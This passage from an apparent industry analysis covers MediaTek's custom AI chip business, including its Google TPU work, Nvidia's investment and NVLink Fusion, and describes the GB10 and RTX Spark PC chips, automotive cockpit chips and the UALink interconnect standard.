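MediaTek therefore still has to obtain its own supplies. On its first-quarter earnings call, MediaTek based its 2027 outlook for AI chips on capacity it had already secured. Nvidia's $3.5 billion can help it pay for more in advance, but MediaTek can't buy capacity that TSMC has already sold.

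Nvidia also has little reason to give up its own share. It was itself short of advanced manufacturing and CoWoS capacity in July, as Chen reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026). If Nvidia gave a packaging slot to an XPU customer, it couldn't use that slot for a GPU, which would normally earn it much more than a chiplet and a share of the switches.

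If Nvidia's GPUs and its customers' XPUs use interchangeable NVHBM stacks, memory makers can produce one part in large volumes and redirect it when one buyer's plans change. In a shortage, though, those customers would compete with Nvidia for the same stacks. The base dies would also add to demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which is already in short supply. Samsung is considering whether its own factories could make the dies if TSMC runs out of capacity, according to the Seoul Economic Daily report.

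## MediaTek's business in custom AI chips

MediaTek began shipping its first AI accelerator in September 2026 and expects $2.5 billion in revenue from it in the last three months of the year. The customer is almost certainly Google, which connects its chips through its own scale-up network. The work that established MediaTek in this market therefore doesn't by itself bring Nvidia any NVLink customers.

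### How a design partner earns money

Customers usually pay a design partner in two stages. During development, the customer pays non-recurring engineering (NRE) fees, which go towards engineers' time, design software, licenses for ready-made circuits and the first set of masks. Once the chip is in production, the partner buys wafers, packaging and testing, and sells the finished chips to the customer at a markup.

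Suppose the fees come to $150 million, development costs the partner $130 million, and each chip sells for $5,000 and costs $3,000 to make. The partner earns $20 million from development. It earns another $20 million from chip sales if the customer buys 10,000 chips, or $2 billion if the customer buys a million. Partners can therefore accept a thin profit on development to win a chip that will sell in large numbers. A customer with a small order may have trouble getting a partner's best engineers.

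Revenue also depends on who buys the memory. If the partner in this example bought $3,000 of HBM for each chip and passed it on at cost, the price would rise to $8,000 but the profit would still be $2,000, so the partner's gross margin would fall from 40 percent to 25 percent. Margins are therefore a poor way to compare design partners whose contracts differ.

Customers can take over more of the work as they gain experience. Some eventually order wafers directly from the factory and pay the partner only for design services, which removes most of the partner's markup. A partner is harder to replace if it owns circuits that the customer can't easily develop.

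### What MediaTek offers

The most important of those circuits for MediaTek are its SerDes, which send data out of the package at high speed. TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026) cites a Commercial Times report that a 336-gigabit SerDes helped MediaTek win a major share of orders for a coming TPU. A faster version, at 400 to 448 gigabits per second, should be ready in the second half of 2027. Industry sources expect MediaTek to use it in bids for that TPU's successor and for Meta's chips.

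This advantage matters less in an NVLink Fusion project because Nvidia's chiplet contains the SerDes for the scale-up network, so MediaTek's SerDes could serve only the XPU's other connections. MediaTek would have less to sell on each chip, but it could also take on customers who would otherwise have needed their own scale-up network.

MediaTek's experience with phones is useful because a phone chip has to do a lot of work on a small battery. Data centers are short of power too, and operators can install more XPUs on the same supply if each one is more efficient. Some of that experience doesn't carry over, because phone chips save much of their energy by switching off idle circuits, and data center operators try to keep their XPUs busy all day.

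In its July earnings remarks, MediaTek (2026) also said it has ready-made designs for memory and other connections, and experience with very large packages using both TSMC's CoWoS and Intel's EMIB-T. EMIB-T is a version of Intel's silicon-bridge packaging with vertical connections through the bridges. MediaTek is developing "3.5D" packages, which combine stacked dies with dies placed side by side. For optical links, MediaTek and the American company Ayar Labs have finished designing several optical engines, which convert between electrical signals and light, according to 三立新聞網's *聯發科結盟MU通訊獨角獸！AI營收2027年超車手機 本土投顧喊破5千* (2026).

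Reuters reported that Tsai called TSMC "our most important partner" on 30 October. MediaTek already sells a phone chip made on TSMC's 2-nanometer process and has several test chips on the A14 process, which TSMC plans to bring into volume production in 2028, according to *As Advanced Packaging Tech Takes Center Stage So Does Taiwan's MediaTek*. Using a process early gives MediaTek's engineers time to learn its faults before a customer's XPU depends on it. MediaTek's long record of large orders probably also helps it get capacity at TSMC.

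### Revenue and forecasts

MediaTek has repeatedly raised its AI forecasts. In October 2025, Tsai expected $1 billion of revenue from cloud AI chips in 2026, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025). MediaTek first raised that forecast in April 2026, reportedly doubling it to $2 billion, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Doubles 2026 AI ASIC Revenue Target to $2B* (2026). Blackwood (2026) reported the latest figures in *MediaTek's Q3'26 financial results*.

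| Date of forecast | AI chip revenue in 2026 | Custom AI chip market in 2027 | MediaTek's target share | Implied revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1 billion | Not in the forecast | Not in the forecast | "Multiple billions" |
| April 2026 | $2 billion | $70–80 billion | 10–15% | $7–12 billion |
| July 2026 | More than $2 billion | $80 billion | 15–20% | $12–16 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | About $80 billion | About 20% | About $16 billion |

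To reach $16 billion in 2027, MediaTek would have to average $4 billion a quarter, 60 percent more than it expects in the fourth quarter of 2026. It said in October that it was still looking for more capacity to meet demand. Tsai told investors that demand for AI would keep growing "for sure", although the rate might vary.

The accelerator will quickly change MediaTek's mix of business. At the exchange rate in the company's guidance, $2.5 billion is about NT$79 billion, or 37 percent of expected fourth-quarter revenue. Phone chips brought in about NT$62 billion in the third quarter, 17 percent less than a year before, so the accelerator will probably overtake them immediately. It should supply about 12 percent of revenue in 2026, and would supply around 46 percent in 2027 if MediaTek reaches $16 billion and its other businesses stay the same size.

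MediaTek seems to expect revenue from those other businesses to fall by up to 18 percent within one quarter. Blackwood points out that the guidance leaves about NT$137 billion for everything except the accelerator, compared with total revenue of NT$168 billion in the third quarter. That total included an undisclosed amount from the accelerator, which only began shipping in September.

Analysts expect still faster growth in 2028. *MediaTek's AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness* (Ansari, 2026) gives consensus forecasts for AI chip revenue of NT$535 billion (about $17 billion) in 2027 and NT$1.4 trillion (about $44 billion) in 2028. The 2028 figure is more than twice MediaTek's entire revenue in 2025. MediaTek has forecast further growth in 2028 but has not given a number.

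At the opening of the Taiwan Weeks event on 3 November, Tsai described MediaTek as expanding beyond phones and connectivity into computing, cars and AI data centers, according to *MediaTek targets global AI leadership as Nvidia invests US$3.5 billion* (Liu, 2026). Of these newer businesses, the data-center chip business has by far the largest published revenue forecast.

### How profitable the chips are

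MediaTek does not publish a margin for the accelerator, but its guidance allows a rough estimate. The company expects a gross margin of about 45 percent in the fourth quarter, down from 46.3 percent in the third. If the margin on its other products stays at 46.3 percent, the accelerator's margin would have to be about 43 percent to bring the average down to 45 percent. The estimate runs from 39 to 47 percent across the guidance range, and it would change if margins on the other products changed.

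July forecasts from the broker KGI (2026) give a similar result. KGI expected MediaTek's annual revenue to rise by NT$1.68 trillion between 2026 and 2028 and its gross profit by NT$728 billion, or 43 percent of the added revenue. Since AI chips account for most of that growth, KGI must have assumed that their gross margin would be close to 43 percent.

Lee described AI chips as a higher-margin business for MediaTek. That appears to be true of operating margin, which also deducts research, sales and administrative costs, but not of gross margin. Those costs don't rise in proportion to sales once a chip is in production. At the midpoints of MediaTek's guidance, fourth-quarter revenue would increase by NT$48 billion and operating expenses by about NT$5 billion. The operating margin would rise from 16.1 percent to about 19 percent. An analyst cited in 三立新聞網's *聯發科Q4怎麼看* (2026) puts the target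 for 2027 at up to 20 percent, whereas KGI's July forecast implies less than 17 percent.

A local broker forecasts up to 3.5 million AI chips for MediaTek in 2027. At that volume, revenue of $16 billion would work out to about $4,600 per chip, and with a 43 percent margin each chip would cost MediaTek about $2,600. That leaves little room for memory, since eight 36 GB stacks of HBM would cost almost $2,900 even at an assumed price of $10 per gigabyte. Google may therefore be paying for some or all of the HBM itself, although MediaTek says it coordinates supplies of memory and substrates for its customers.

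MediaTek has already committed a lot of cash to increasing production. Its inventories reached NT$153.5 billion at the end of September, up 56 percent in three months and already above the NT$145 billion that KGI had forecast for the end of the year. Operating cash flow fell to negative NT$4.3 billion for the quarter, from NT$24.3 billion in the previous one. If the chips ship on time, MediaTek should recover most of this money over the following quarters.

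### The work on Google's TPU

MediaTek describes its first customer for custom chips only as a major American cloud company. Before its July results, it had not publicly named Google as a customer for these chips. However, Ryan Shrout of Shrout Research calls MediaTek a Google TPU design partner in GamesBeat's *Nvidia to invest $3.5B in MediaTek for AI edge-to-cloud computing*, and KGI lists two TPU projects, code-named Zebrafish and Humufish.

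Zebrafish is the accelerator that began shipping in September, and Humufish is its successor. Sources appear to use different generation numbers for the same two chips. KGI calls them TPU v8x and v9, while Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* labels Humufish v8e. Taiwanese press reports cited by TrendForce call MediaTek's two projects v7e and v8e.

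Broadcom has been Google's main partner on the TPU for years. The Information reported in March 2025 that Google was bringing in MediaTek as well, partly because MediaTek had a strong relationship with TSMC and charged less per chip than Broadcom. Google was keeping Broadcom as a partner, and the two companies seem to handle separate versions of the TPU, so Google can compare their prices and has an alternative if one is late.

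Google and MediaTek have not published how they divide the work on a chip. The press generally reports that Google designs the computing circuits, while MediaTek designs the input and output circuits and does much of the work needed to turn the design into a finished package. This division fits reports that MediaTek won TPU orders with its SerDes, and it would make MediaTek's role narrower than designing a whole accelerator. Liu (2026) nevertheless reports in *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges* that MediaTek's TPU orders appear to challenge Broadcom's position, and that industry watchers credit the breadth of MediaTek's services.

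Humufish is riskier than Zebrafish because it relies on packaging that MediaTek has not yet used in volume for an AI accelerator. MediaTek said its next program would use only Intel's EMIB-T, with tape-out planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *MediaTek Says Its Next-Gen Program Will Only Use Intel’s EMIB-T For Packaging*. Using EMIB-T avoids the queue for CoWoS, but MediaTek's output will depend on how many good packages Intel can produce. Counterpoint Research calls the change a major execution risk. Its forecast that MediaTek will account for about 26 percent of AI server ASIC shipments by 2028 assumes enough CoWoS capacity and adequate EMIB-T yields.

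By the end of October, there were rumors of a delay and low yields. Liu (2026) reported in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* that Tsai and David Ku, MediaTek's chief financial officer, said production was still on track for the first quarter of 2028. Counterpoint Research had expected it in late 2027. Even a two-quarter delay would remove much of the growth that analysts expect for 2028, unless Google bought more of the older chip in the meantime.

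None of this work requires NVLink. Google built its scale-up network and its TPU software to work together, and it already has the racks and switches. If it moved to NVLink, it would have to replace much of that system and buy parts from Nvidia, whose GPUs compete with the TPU. Nvidia can still benefit indirectly, because a customer considering an NVLink XPU can see that MediaTek has taken a large accelerator into production.

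### Customers for NVLink Fusion through MediaTek

Huang and Tsai discussed customers, without naming any, in a joint interview with foreign media after the August announcement. According to 高, Huang said some customers had already committed to NVLink Fusion and that customer demand was driving the collaboration. Tsai said MediaTek was in talks with some customers and was pursuing some projects jointly with Nvidia.

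Huang's statement covers all of NVLink Fusion, so the committed customers may not be MediaTek's. Amazon had already agreed to use Nvidia's interconnect with its own chips, in a deal that also included 2 million more Nvidia components, according to the Bloomberg report that TrendForce cites. Tsai's answer is the better guide to MediaTek's own position at the time, though talks may not lead to orders.

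MediaTek has since confirmed a second customer for its AI accelerators, with the first revenue due in 2028. It did not disclose the customer's name or the contract's value, according to TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026). The analyst cited by 三立新聞網 describes the customer as non-Chinese.

This customer could be using NVLink Fusion, which MediaTek has offered since May 2025, but the timing doesn't show whether it is. MediaTek's second accelerator needs more than a year to go from tape-out to volume production, so a different chip due in 2028 was probably in development, or at least under discussion, before Nvidia bought the bonds. MediaTek also supports UALink, the competing scale-up standard, and a large customer might bring its own network, as Google did.

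In the interview, Tsai described a wide market for the partnership, from hyperscalers' chips to corporate data centers, newer cloud companies and desktop AI computers. The realistic market for XPUs is narrower, because few corporate data centers need enough identical accelerators to justify the engineering fees. The best prospects are probably large AI developers and cloud companies that can order hundreds of thousands of chips but don't have their own scale-up network.

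### MediaTek's competitors

The market for design partners is growing as custom chips become more common. TrendForce forecasts that servers based on these chips will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026 and nearly 40 percent by 2030. The table compares MediaTek with four competitors.

| Design partner | AI accelerator work | One of the first six NVLink Fusion adopters? |
|---|---|---|
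| MediaTek | Google's TPU; an unnamed second customer from 2028 | Yes |
| Broadcom | Google's TPU; an accelerator for OpenAI | No |
| Marvell | Custom products for Google and other cloud companies | Yes |
| Alchip | A 3-nanometer accelerator for a North American customer | Yes |
| GUC | Design services for custom chips, closely tied to TSMC | No |

Broadcom is by far the largest company in this business. Its AI revenue, which included networking chips, was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year, so MediaTek could reach its 2027 target and still be smaller than Broadcom was two years earlier. Broadcom also has its own SerDes and network switches, and can sell a customer the accelerator and the scale-up network together. MediaTek needs an outside partner such as Nvidia to make a comparable offer.

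The Taiwanese companies Alchip and GUC (Global Unichip) are smaller than MediaTek. According to TrendForce, the 3-nanometer accelerator of Alchip's North American customer entered mass production in May 2026. TrendForce links Alchip's outlook to Amazon's Trainium 3. Alchip also plans to tape out 2-nanometer projects by the end of the year. TSMC is GUC's largest shareholder, which gives GUC a closer formal tie to the foundry than MediaTek has.

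Marvell is MediaTek's most direct competitor for NVLink Fusion projects because it also has Nvidia's technology and investment. It became a more serious competitor for Google's business in August 2026, when it disclosed a custom-chip deal connected with the TPU and warrants for Google to buy up to 58.97 million Marvell shares. According to TrendForce, Google earns one of the warrants' 240 tranches for each $500 million of revenue and has until Marvell's 2033 financial year to earn them all.

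The warrants work like a volume discount. Each tranche covers at most about 246,000 shares, so it is worth up to about $24.6 million, or about 5 percent of the $500 million, for every $100 by which Marvell's share price exceeds the price Google must pay. The discount grows if Marvell's shares rise, which they probably would if Google placed very large orders.

To earn all the tranches, Google would have to generate about $18 billion of revenue a year for Marvell on average, more than MediaTek hopes to earn from AI chips in 2027. Google may never buy that much, but it now earns shares by ordering from Marvell. That gives it a reason to move some later TPU work to Marvell, and a strong position when it negotiates prices with MediaTek.

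## The chips for personal computers and cars

MediaTek is still looking for XPU customers, but computers with a chip it developed with Nvidia are already on sale. That chip, GB10, powers the DGX Spark workstation, and Nvidia uses essentially the same chip in RTX Spark, its line for Windows PCs. The two companies have worked together on cars for longer but have published far less about the results.

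### How the companies divided the work on GB10

GB10 has two dies in one package, and TSMC makes both on a 3-nanometer process. In slides for the 2025 Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA (2025) described one die with 20 processor cores, the memory controller and the connections for storage, USB and displays, and another with a Blackwell-generation GPU. MediaTek built the first die and Nvidia built the second. NVLink-C2C, the short-range link that Nvidia also offers to XPU designers, connects the two dies. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (CPU from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* reports that the processor die is marked with MediaTek's name and the date 28 August 2024.

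MediaTek did most of the development work on the chip, according to ServeTheHome, although Nvidia sells it under its own name. The processor has ten Cortex-X925 cores for demanding work and ten Cortex-A725 cores, which use less power. Arm designs and licenses both types of core, while MediaTek turned them into a working processor and built the memory system around it. MediaTek (2025) similarly describes its contribution as experience with efficient processors, memory and high-speed interfaces.

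ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) explains that MediaTek also had to build some of Nvidia's circuits into its own die, including a display controller and one end of the C2C link. Before manufacture, the companies modeled how the GPU's memory traffic would pass through MediaTek's memory system and ran their hardware designs and software together on emulators. The first version of the silicon worked without a redesign. This success is the best public evidence that MediaTek can combine Nvidia's parts with its own, although an XPU with HBM, a Fusion chiplet and more than ten times the power consumption is harder to build.

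### Large but slow memory

In a desktop PC with a graphics card, the GPU has its own memory, and a model that doesn't fit there runs much more slowly or not at all. GB10's CPU and GPU share 128 GB of LPDDR5X memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* compares the chip with the RTX 5070, a graphics card with the same number of GPU cores. The card has only 12 GB of memory but reads it at 672 GB/s, compared with 273 GB/s for GB10.

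Nvidia's slides gave a higher memory bandwidth, about 301 GB/s, which is the most the memory interface supports with its 256 connections running at 9.4 gigabits per second each. The finished computer runs them at about 8.5 gigabits per second. The GPU reaches this memory through MediaTek's die, over a link that carries about 600 GB/s, presumably counting both directions, so the link does not limit the GPU's memory bandwidth. A wider memory interface would be faster but would need more space and more memory chips, a drawback for a chip that also has to fit into laptops.

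Nvidia advertises 1 petaflop of AI performance, or a thousand trillion operations a second. LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* (2025) specifies that this is for "sparse" four-bit arithmetic, in which the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Without that shortcut, the peak is half as high. The chip is rated at 140 watts, and the computer's 240-watt supply also powers its storage, fast network adapter and attached devices. According to Nvidia, two machines connected through the adapter can run a model of up to 405 billion parameters. At half a byte each, those parameters take up 203 GB of the combined 256 GB of memory.

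DGX Spark went on sale on 15 October 2025. Tom's Hardware reviewed a $4,000 unit, and Volvoikar (2026) gave a range of $3,999 to $4,699 in June. By 28 November 2026, an in-stock GB10 machine cost $7,901, and ASUS had sold out of its $5,999 version, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). Higher memory prices probably explain much of the increase, since 128 GB is an unusually large amount of memory for a small computer.

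### How fast language models run on GB10

LMSYS, the group that develops SGLang, tested an early DGX Spark that Nvidia supplied. The table shows some of the results. The Llama and DeepSeek models ran in SGLang, a program for running language models, with one byte per parameter. OpenAI's gpt-oss model ran in another such program, Ollama, with about half a byte per parameter.

| Model | Requests at once | Prompt tokens processed per second | Tokens generated per second, all requests |
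|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 7,991 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 7,949 | 368 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 8 | 2,074 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 803 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1 | 2,053 | 49.7 |

LMSYS names memory bandwidth as DGX Spark's main limit, and the machine's speed on Llama 3.1 70B supports this. The machine has to read about 70 GB from memory to generate each token. At 273 GB/s that takes 0.26 seconds, so it could generate at most 3.9 tokens a second. It generated 2.7, about 70 percent of the limit and slower than most people read. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card was four times as fast as DGX Spark on gpt-oss-20B, at 205 tokens a second, but its 32 GB of memory can't hold Llama 3.1 70B at this precision.

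Mixture-of-experts models suit GB10 much better, because they need a lot of memory but read only a small part of it for each token. The larger gpt-oss-120B takes up about 60 GB but uses only around 5 billion parameters for each token. AIMultiple's *DGX Spark Alternatives* reports that the model runs at 38.55 tokens a second on DGX Spark, 14 times as fast as Llama 3.1 70B. ServeTheHome got only 14.48 tokens a second from the same model using Ollama's default settings, which suggests that the choice of software greatly affects speed.

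Software can also partly overcome the bandwidth limit. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all together, so it reads its parameters once for several tokens. LMSYS reports that this made some models up to twice as fast.

Processing a prompt depends more on computation, where Nvidia's GPU is strong. On gpt-oss-120B, AIMultiple lists 1,723 prompt tokens a second for DGX Spark and 340 for Strix Halo, the competing chip that AMD sells as Ryzen AI Max. At those rates, DGX Spark would process a 10,000-token document in 6 seconds and Strix Halo would take 29. Generating a 500-token answer would take DGX Spark another 13 seconds.

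Tom's Hardware also found DGX Spark much faster than an AMD machine at processing prompts, and usually faster at generating text. The gap was smallest on Gemma 3 27B, a dense model that both machines struggled with. DGX Spark generated an image with the Flux.2 Klein model in just over a minute, a quarter of the AMD machine's time. It also made short videos with LTX-2, then a new model, while the same software repeatedly hung or crashed on the AMD machine. For someone who often tries new models, that reliability may matter more than a difference in tokens per second.

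### RTX Spark and Windows on Arm

Nvidia announced RTX Spark at the Computex trade show in 2026, and the first PCs went on sale on 16 October. Its processor, N1X, comes in two versions. Nvidia lists one with 20 CPU cores and 6,144 GPU cores, the same as GB10, and another with 18 CPU cores and 5,120 GPU cores. Both run Windows 11, whereas DGX Spark runs a version of Linux. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X far behind Apple M5 Max* describes RTX Spark as an 80-watt chip, so a laptop may not sustain the speeds that a 140-watt DGX Spark reaches.

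The initial partners were Microsoft, Dell, HP, MSI, Lenovo and ASUS, according to Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*. Small desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI followed on 18 November. Models from Acer, Gigabyte, HP and Microsoft are coming, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, which reprints Nvidia's press release. These desktops have 10-gigabit Ethernet instead of DGX Spark's 200-gigabit adapter, so they are less suitable for running one model across two linked machines.

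Compatibility is the main risk for buyers. Developers wrote most Windows programs for x86, the processor design that Intel and AMD use. An Arm processor can't run x86 instructions directly, so Windows translates them as the program runs, which takes extra time. The new Arm version of Adobe's Illustrator, for example, runs up to 30 percent faster than the translated version, according to the press release. Adobe now also offers an Arm version of InDesign and a public test version of Substance 3D Painter, a program for adding surfaces to 3D models.

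Anti-cheat software, which many online games use, is a further problem. Windows can translate ordinary programs but not drivers, the low-level components that some of this software relies on, so its developers have to produce Arm versions. Windows Central's *I tested RTX Spark, and here's what I learned* reports that anti-cheat developers, Adobe and Blender all adapted their software for the launch. The CPU part of a CUDA program still has to run on Arm, either natively or through translation, but the GPU part can use the same Nvidia platform as in a data center.

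In Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026), Nvidia's Jeff Fisher called agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for their user, "the future of personal computing". Running agents on the PC keeps files private and avoids paying a cloud company for every token. Nvidia's Switchyard software sends everyday tasks to a model on the PC but still sends harder ones to the cloud.

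Savings on cloud fees alone would rarely justify the price. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports that an ASUS RTX Spark desktop generated a total of 40 tokens a second when StorageReview gave it eight requests at once. Running day and night, it would produce about 1.26 billion tokens a year. At a cloud price of $1 per million, those tokens would cost about $1,260, so a $6,000 computer would take almost five years to pay for itself, not counting electricity. Savings on prompt tokens would shorten that time, but few people keep a PC busy all day. Privacy, experimentation and work that needs CUDA are better reasons to buy one.

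### Reviews and sales

Reviewers liked RTX Spark more for AI than for games. Tom's Hardware was impressed by how Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra ran local models but concluded that gaming "isn't its strong suit". Windows Central tested the same laptop for a week and called the chip a "beast" at some tasks but not all. *Surface Laptop Ultra review* (Hardawar, 2026) judged the laptop the most powerful Surface so far but still behind Apple.

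Sales are harder to judge. In August, before the launch, ASUS said the market response to its RTX Spark laptops had "far exceeded our expectations" (Hunt, 2026, *ASUS laptops with NVIDIA RTX Spark chips are in high demand*). That demand came from retailers ordering stock, and ASUS did not say how many units they ordered. Retailers may have ordered early because they expected shortages, so their orders are weak evidence of how many people want a Windows laptop with an Nvidia processor at these prices.

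### Competition from Apple, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm

Nvidia is positioning RTX Spark mainly as a competitor to the MacBook Pro, which many AI developers use. Apple's chips also let the CPU and GPU share memory, and some read it much faster. Tom's Hardware lists the Mac Studio desktop's memory bandwidth as 546 GB/s, twice DGX Spark's, and expects the Mac to generate text faster. But Macs can't run CUDA on their own GPUs, so developers whose programs will eventually run on Nvidia hardware have a reason to choose RTX Spark even if a Mac is faster.

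AMD's Strix Halo competes on price. On 28 November, a 128 GB machine with that chip started at $3,499.99, compared with $5,999.99 for RTX Spark, according to Voltgrid News. Strix Halo runs ordinary Windows programs without translation, and its memory bandwidth of 256 GB/s is close to GB10's. In StorageReview's tests of Qwen3.8 27B, a $3,999.99 machine from Corsair was the fastest for a single user, at 19.8 tokens a second, although the ASUS machine was faster with eight requests. Buyers who mostly want to chat with one local model therefore have little reason to pay more for Nvidia.

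Qualcomm has sold Arm processors for Windows PCs for years, and its current Snapdragon X2 relies on the same translation as RTX Spark to run x86 programs. Qualcomm and Nvidia each benefit when the other persuades a software developer to support Arm. RTX Spark's clearest advantages over Qualcomm's chips are its large GPU and support for CUDA.

Intel's processors have the broadest software support because developers have written Windows programs for x86 for decades. In September 2025, Intel agreed with Nvidia to build x86 PC chips that include Nvidia's RTX graphics. Nvidia therefore has another partner for PC processors besides MediaTek, and a successful Intel chip could take some customers who would otherwise consider RTX Spark.

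### MediaTek's place on the roadmap to 2030

At Computex, Nvidia showed a Spark roadmap that runs to 2030 and includes Vera Rubin Spark and Rosa Feynman Spark, named after its data-center processors and GPUs. ServeTheHome interprets the August deal as confirmation that MediaTek will help develop these chips. Nvidia now designs its own Arm cores for the Vera data-center processor, so it could plausibly have dropped MediaTek.

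The announcement is less specific about MediaTek's part in the joint chips. Nvidia promises "multiple generations" of them but doesn't name them or say who will supply the processor cores. If Nvidia puts its own Vera cores into the next Spark chip, MediaTek might be left with the memory system, the other connections and fitting everything together. A processor's name doesn't establish whose cores it uses, since Nvidia calls GB10's processor "Grace" even though its cores are different from those in the data-center chip of that name.

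MediaTek would still have important work to do in that case, because memory bandwidth limits GB10's performance more than anything else. Doubling the bandwidth would raise the maximum speed for Llama 3.1 70B from 3.9 to 7.8 tokens a second without any change to the GPU.

Nvidia and MediaTek were working together on DGX Spark and RTX Spark well before August, so the new element is their public commitment to later generations. 高 of ETtoday reported that Huang and Tsai, in their interview after the announcement, called the partnership a large-scale engineering integration. ETtoday also reported that Huang described a ten-year plan. Neither company has published a contract obliging it to follow such a plan.

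### Cockpit chips and driving computers

A modern car can have two powerful computers. The cockpit computer runs the displays, navigation, voice assistant and entertainment. The driving computer uses data from cameras, radar and other sensors to work out what is around the car, and helps to steer and brake. At 100 kilometers an hour, a car travels 2.8 meters in a tenth of a second, so the driving computer has to respond within a guaranteed time. Car makers also have to plan for the driving computer failing, for example by adding a backup computer that can bring the car to a safe stop.

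The failure of a cockpit chip is usually less dangerous, although the chip may also display warning lights and the reversing camera's picture. Its work is closer to that of a phone or tablet chip, which helps explain why MediaTek entered this part of the market. MediaTek's Dimensity Auto line includes cockpit chips that use Nvidia's AI technology and RTX graphics. The companies announced their automotive partnership in May 2023, and MediaTek presented four cockpit chips with Nvidia graphics in March 2024.

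The graphics can draw detailed maps, games or a 3D view of the car's surroundings. The AI circuits let the car run a voice assistant without a mobile connection, such as in a tunnel. Memory bandwidth is a limit here too. A model with 7 billion parameters at half a byte each has to read 3.5 GB for every token, so generating 20 tokens a second would take 70 GB/s, not counting the displays and navigation, which share the same memory.

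Nvidia says MediaTek's Dimensity Auto chips "can work alongside" DRIVE AGX, Nvidia's driving computer. Car makers don't have to buy both. In a car that has both, DRIVE AGX could recognize nearby vehicles and lane markings and send their positions to the MediaTek chip, which would draw them for the driver. The companies don't explain how the two computers would be connected or how much software they would share.

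Volvo uses DRIVE AGX in the EX90, and Mercedes-Benz uses it in the current CLA. Nvidia announced in January 2025 that Toyota would build its next generation of vehicles on it. In their August announcement, Nvidia and MediaTek did not name a car maker that uses Dimensity Auto with Nvidia graphics. Car makers often buy the two computers from different suppliers, so a DRIVE AGX customer is not necessarily a MediaTek customer.

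Nvidia's own plans could also reduce the need for a separate MediaTek chip. When Nvidia introduced DRIVE Thor, its newer driving computer, it said the computer was powerful enough to run the cockpit as well. Using one computer for both jobs saves wiring and parts, but the car maker must ensure that a crashed game or map can't interfere with the brakes. Separate chips make that easier and let the car maker sell a cheaper version with the same displays but less driver assistance.

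### Qualcomm's lead in cars

Qualcomm is the strongest competitor because it already sells chips for both the cockpit and driver assistance. Many car makers use its Snapdragon cockpit chips, and it worked with BMW to develop the driver-assistance system in the new iX3. Its Snapdragon Ride Flex can run both functions on a single chip. Qualcomm's automotive revenue was almost $4 billion in its 2025 financial year.

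Together, MediaTek and Nvidia can offer a comparable combination, with stronger graphics and access to Nvidia's AI software. But to switch, a car maker that has spent years building its displays and apps on Qualcomm's chips would have to adapt and retest them. It would normally do so only for a new model, and a chip it chooses now may not reach showrooms for several years.

The automotive part of the August deal is almost entirely a continuation of existing work. Nvidia and MediaTek promised to develop further generations of Dimensity Auto, but announced no new chip, car maker or launch date. Their commitment to PCs is firmer, because Nvidia has a public roadmap and several manufacturers already sell computers with the current chip.

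The companies have not disclosed sales volumes or revenue for the PC or car chips, or how much MediaTek earns from each GB10 or N1X. For illustration, if Nvidia paid MediaTek $200 per chip and PC makers sold a million Spark machines a year, MediaTek would receive $200 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what it expects from its AI accelerator in the last three months of 2026 alone.

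## The rival ways of linking custom AI chips

A company that designs an XPU and doesn't want NVLink can adopt UALink, an open standard that AMD and many other companies support. It can also run its scale-up network over Ethernet, or build a private network as Google and Amazon have done. AMD's MI300X platform links every pair of its eight GPUs directly, but larger groups generally need switches. By December 2026 Ethernet was the strongest open option because suppliers already had switches for it. Marvell had just canceled its native UALink switches.

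### UALink

UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link) began in May 2024. It combines Ethernet technology with the shared-memory protocol of AMD's Infinity Fabric, according to ABI Research's *UALink versus NVLink*. Broadcom was in the original group but later promoted its own Ethernet design. The UALink Consortium represents more than 85 companies, and Converge Digest lists AMD, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Google and AWS among its founding members. Google and AWS already have their own scale-up networks, so membership doesn't commit a company to using the standard.

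Like NVLink, UALink lets one accelerator use another's memory directly. A read works like this:

1. The accelerator issues a load instruction for an address that belongs to another accelerator in the group, which UALink calls a pod.
2. Its UALink circuits attach the other accelerator's 10-bit identifier and pack the request into a fixed 640-byte unit, together with any other requests that are waiting.
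3. A switch reads the identifier and forwards the request.
4. The receiving accelerator translates the address into a location in its own memory, reads the data and sends it back.

The receiver reports to the sender how much free buffer space it has, so the sender never transmits more than the receiver can hold. If interference corrupts a unit of data, the two ends of that link repeat the transfer between themselves.

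AIwire's *UALink Consortium Releases the Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Specification* (2025) reported that the specification the consortium ratified in April 2025 allows pods of up to 1,024 accelerators, which is also the number of identifiers that ten bits allow. The first pods would be smaller. UALink does not allow links between switches, so every switch needs a port for every accelerator. Marvell's planned switch had a capacity of 115 terabits per second, enough for about 575 ports at one lane each.

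Each UALink lane carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction, and the chip's designer decides how many lanes to include. Matching NVLink 6's bandwidth would take 72 lanes. According to insideHPC's *UALink Consortium Releases Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Spec* (2025), the consortium claims that UALink's circuits need significantly less die area, which would reduce power and cost.

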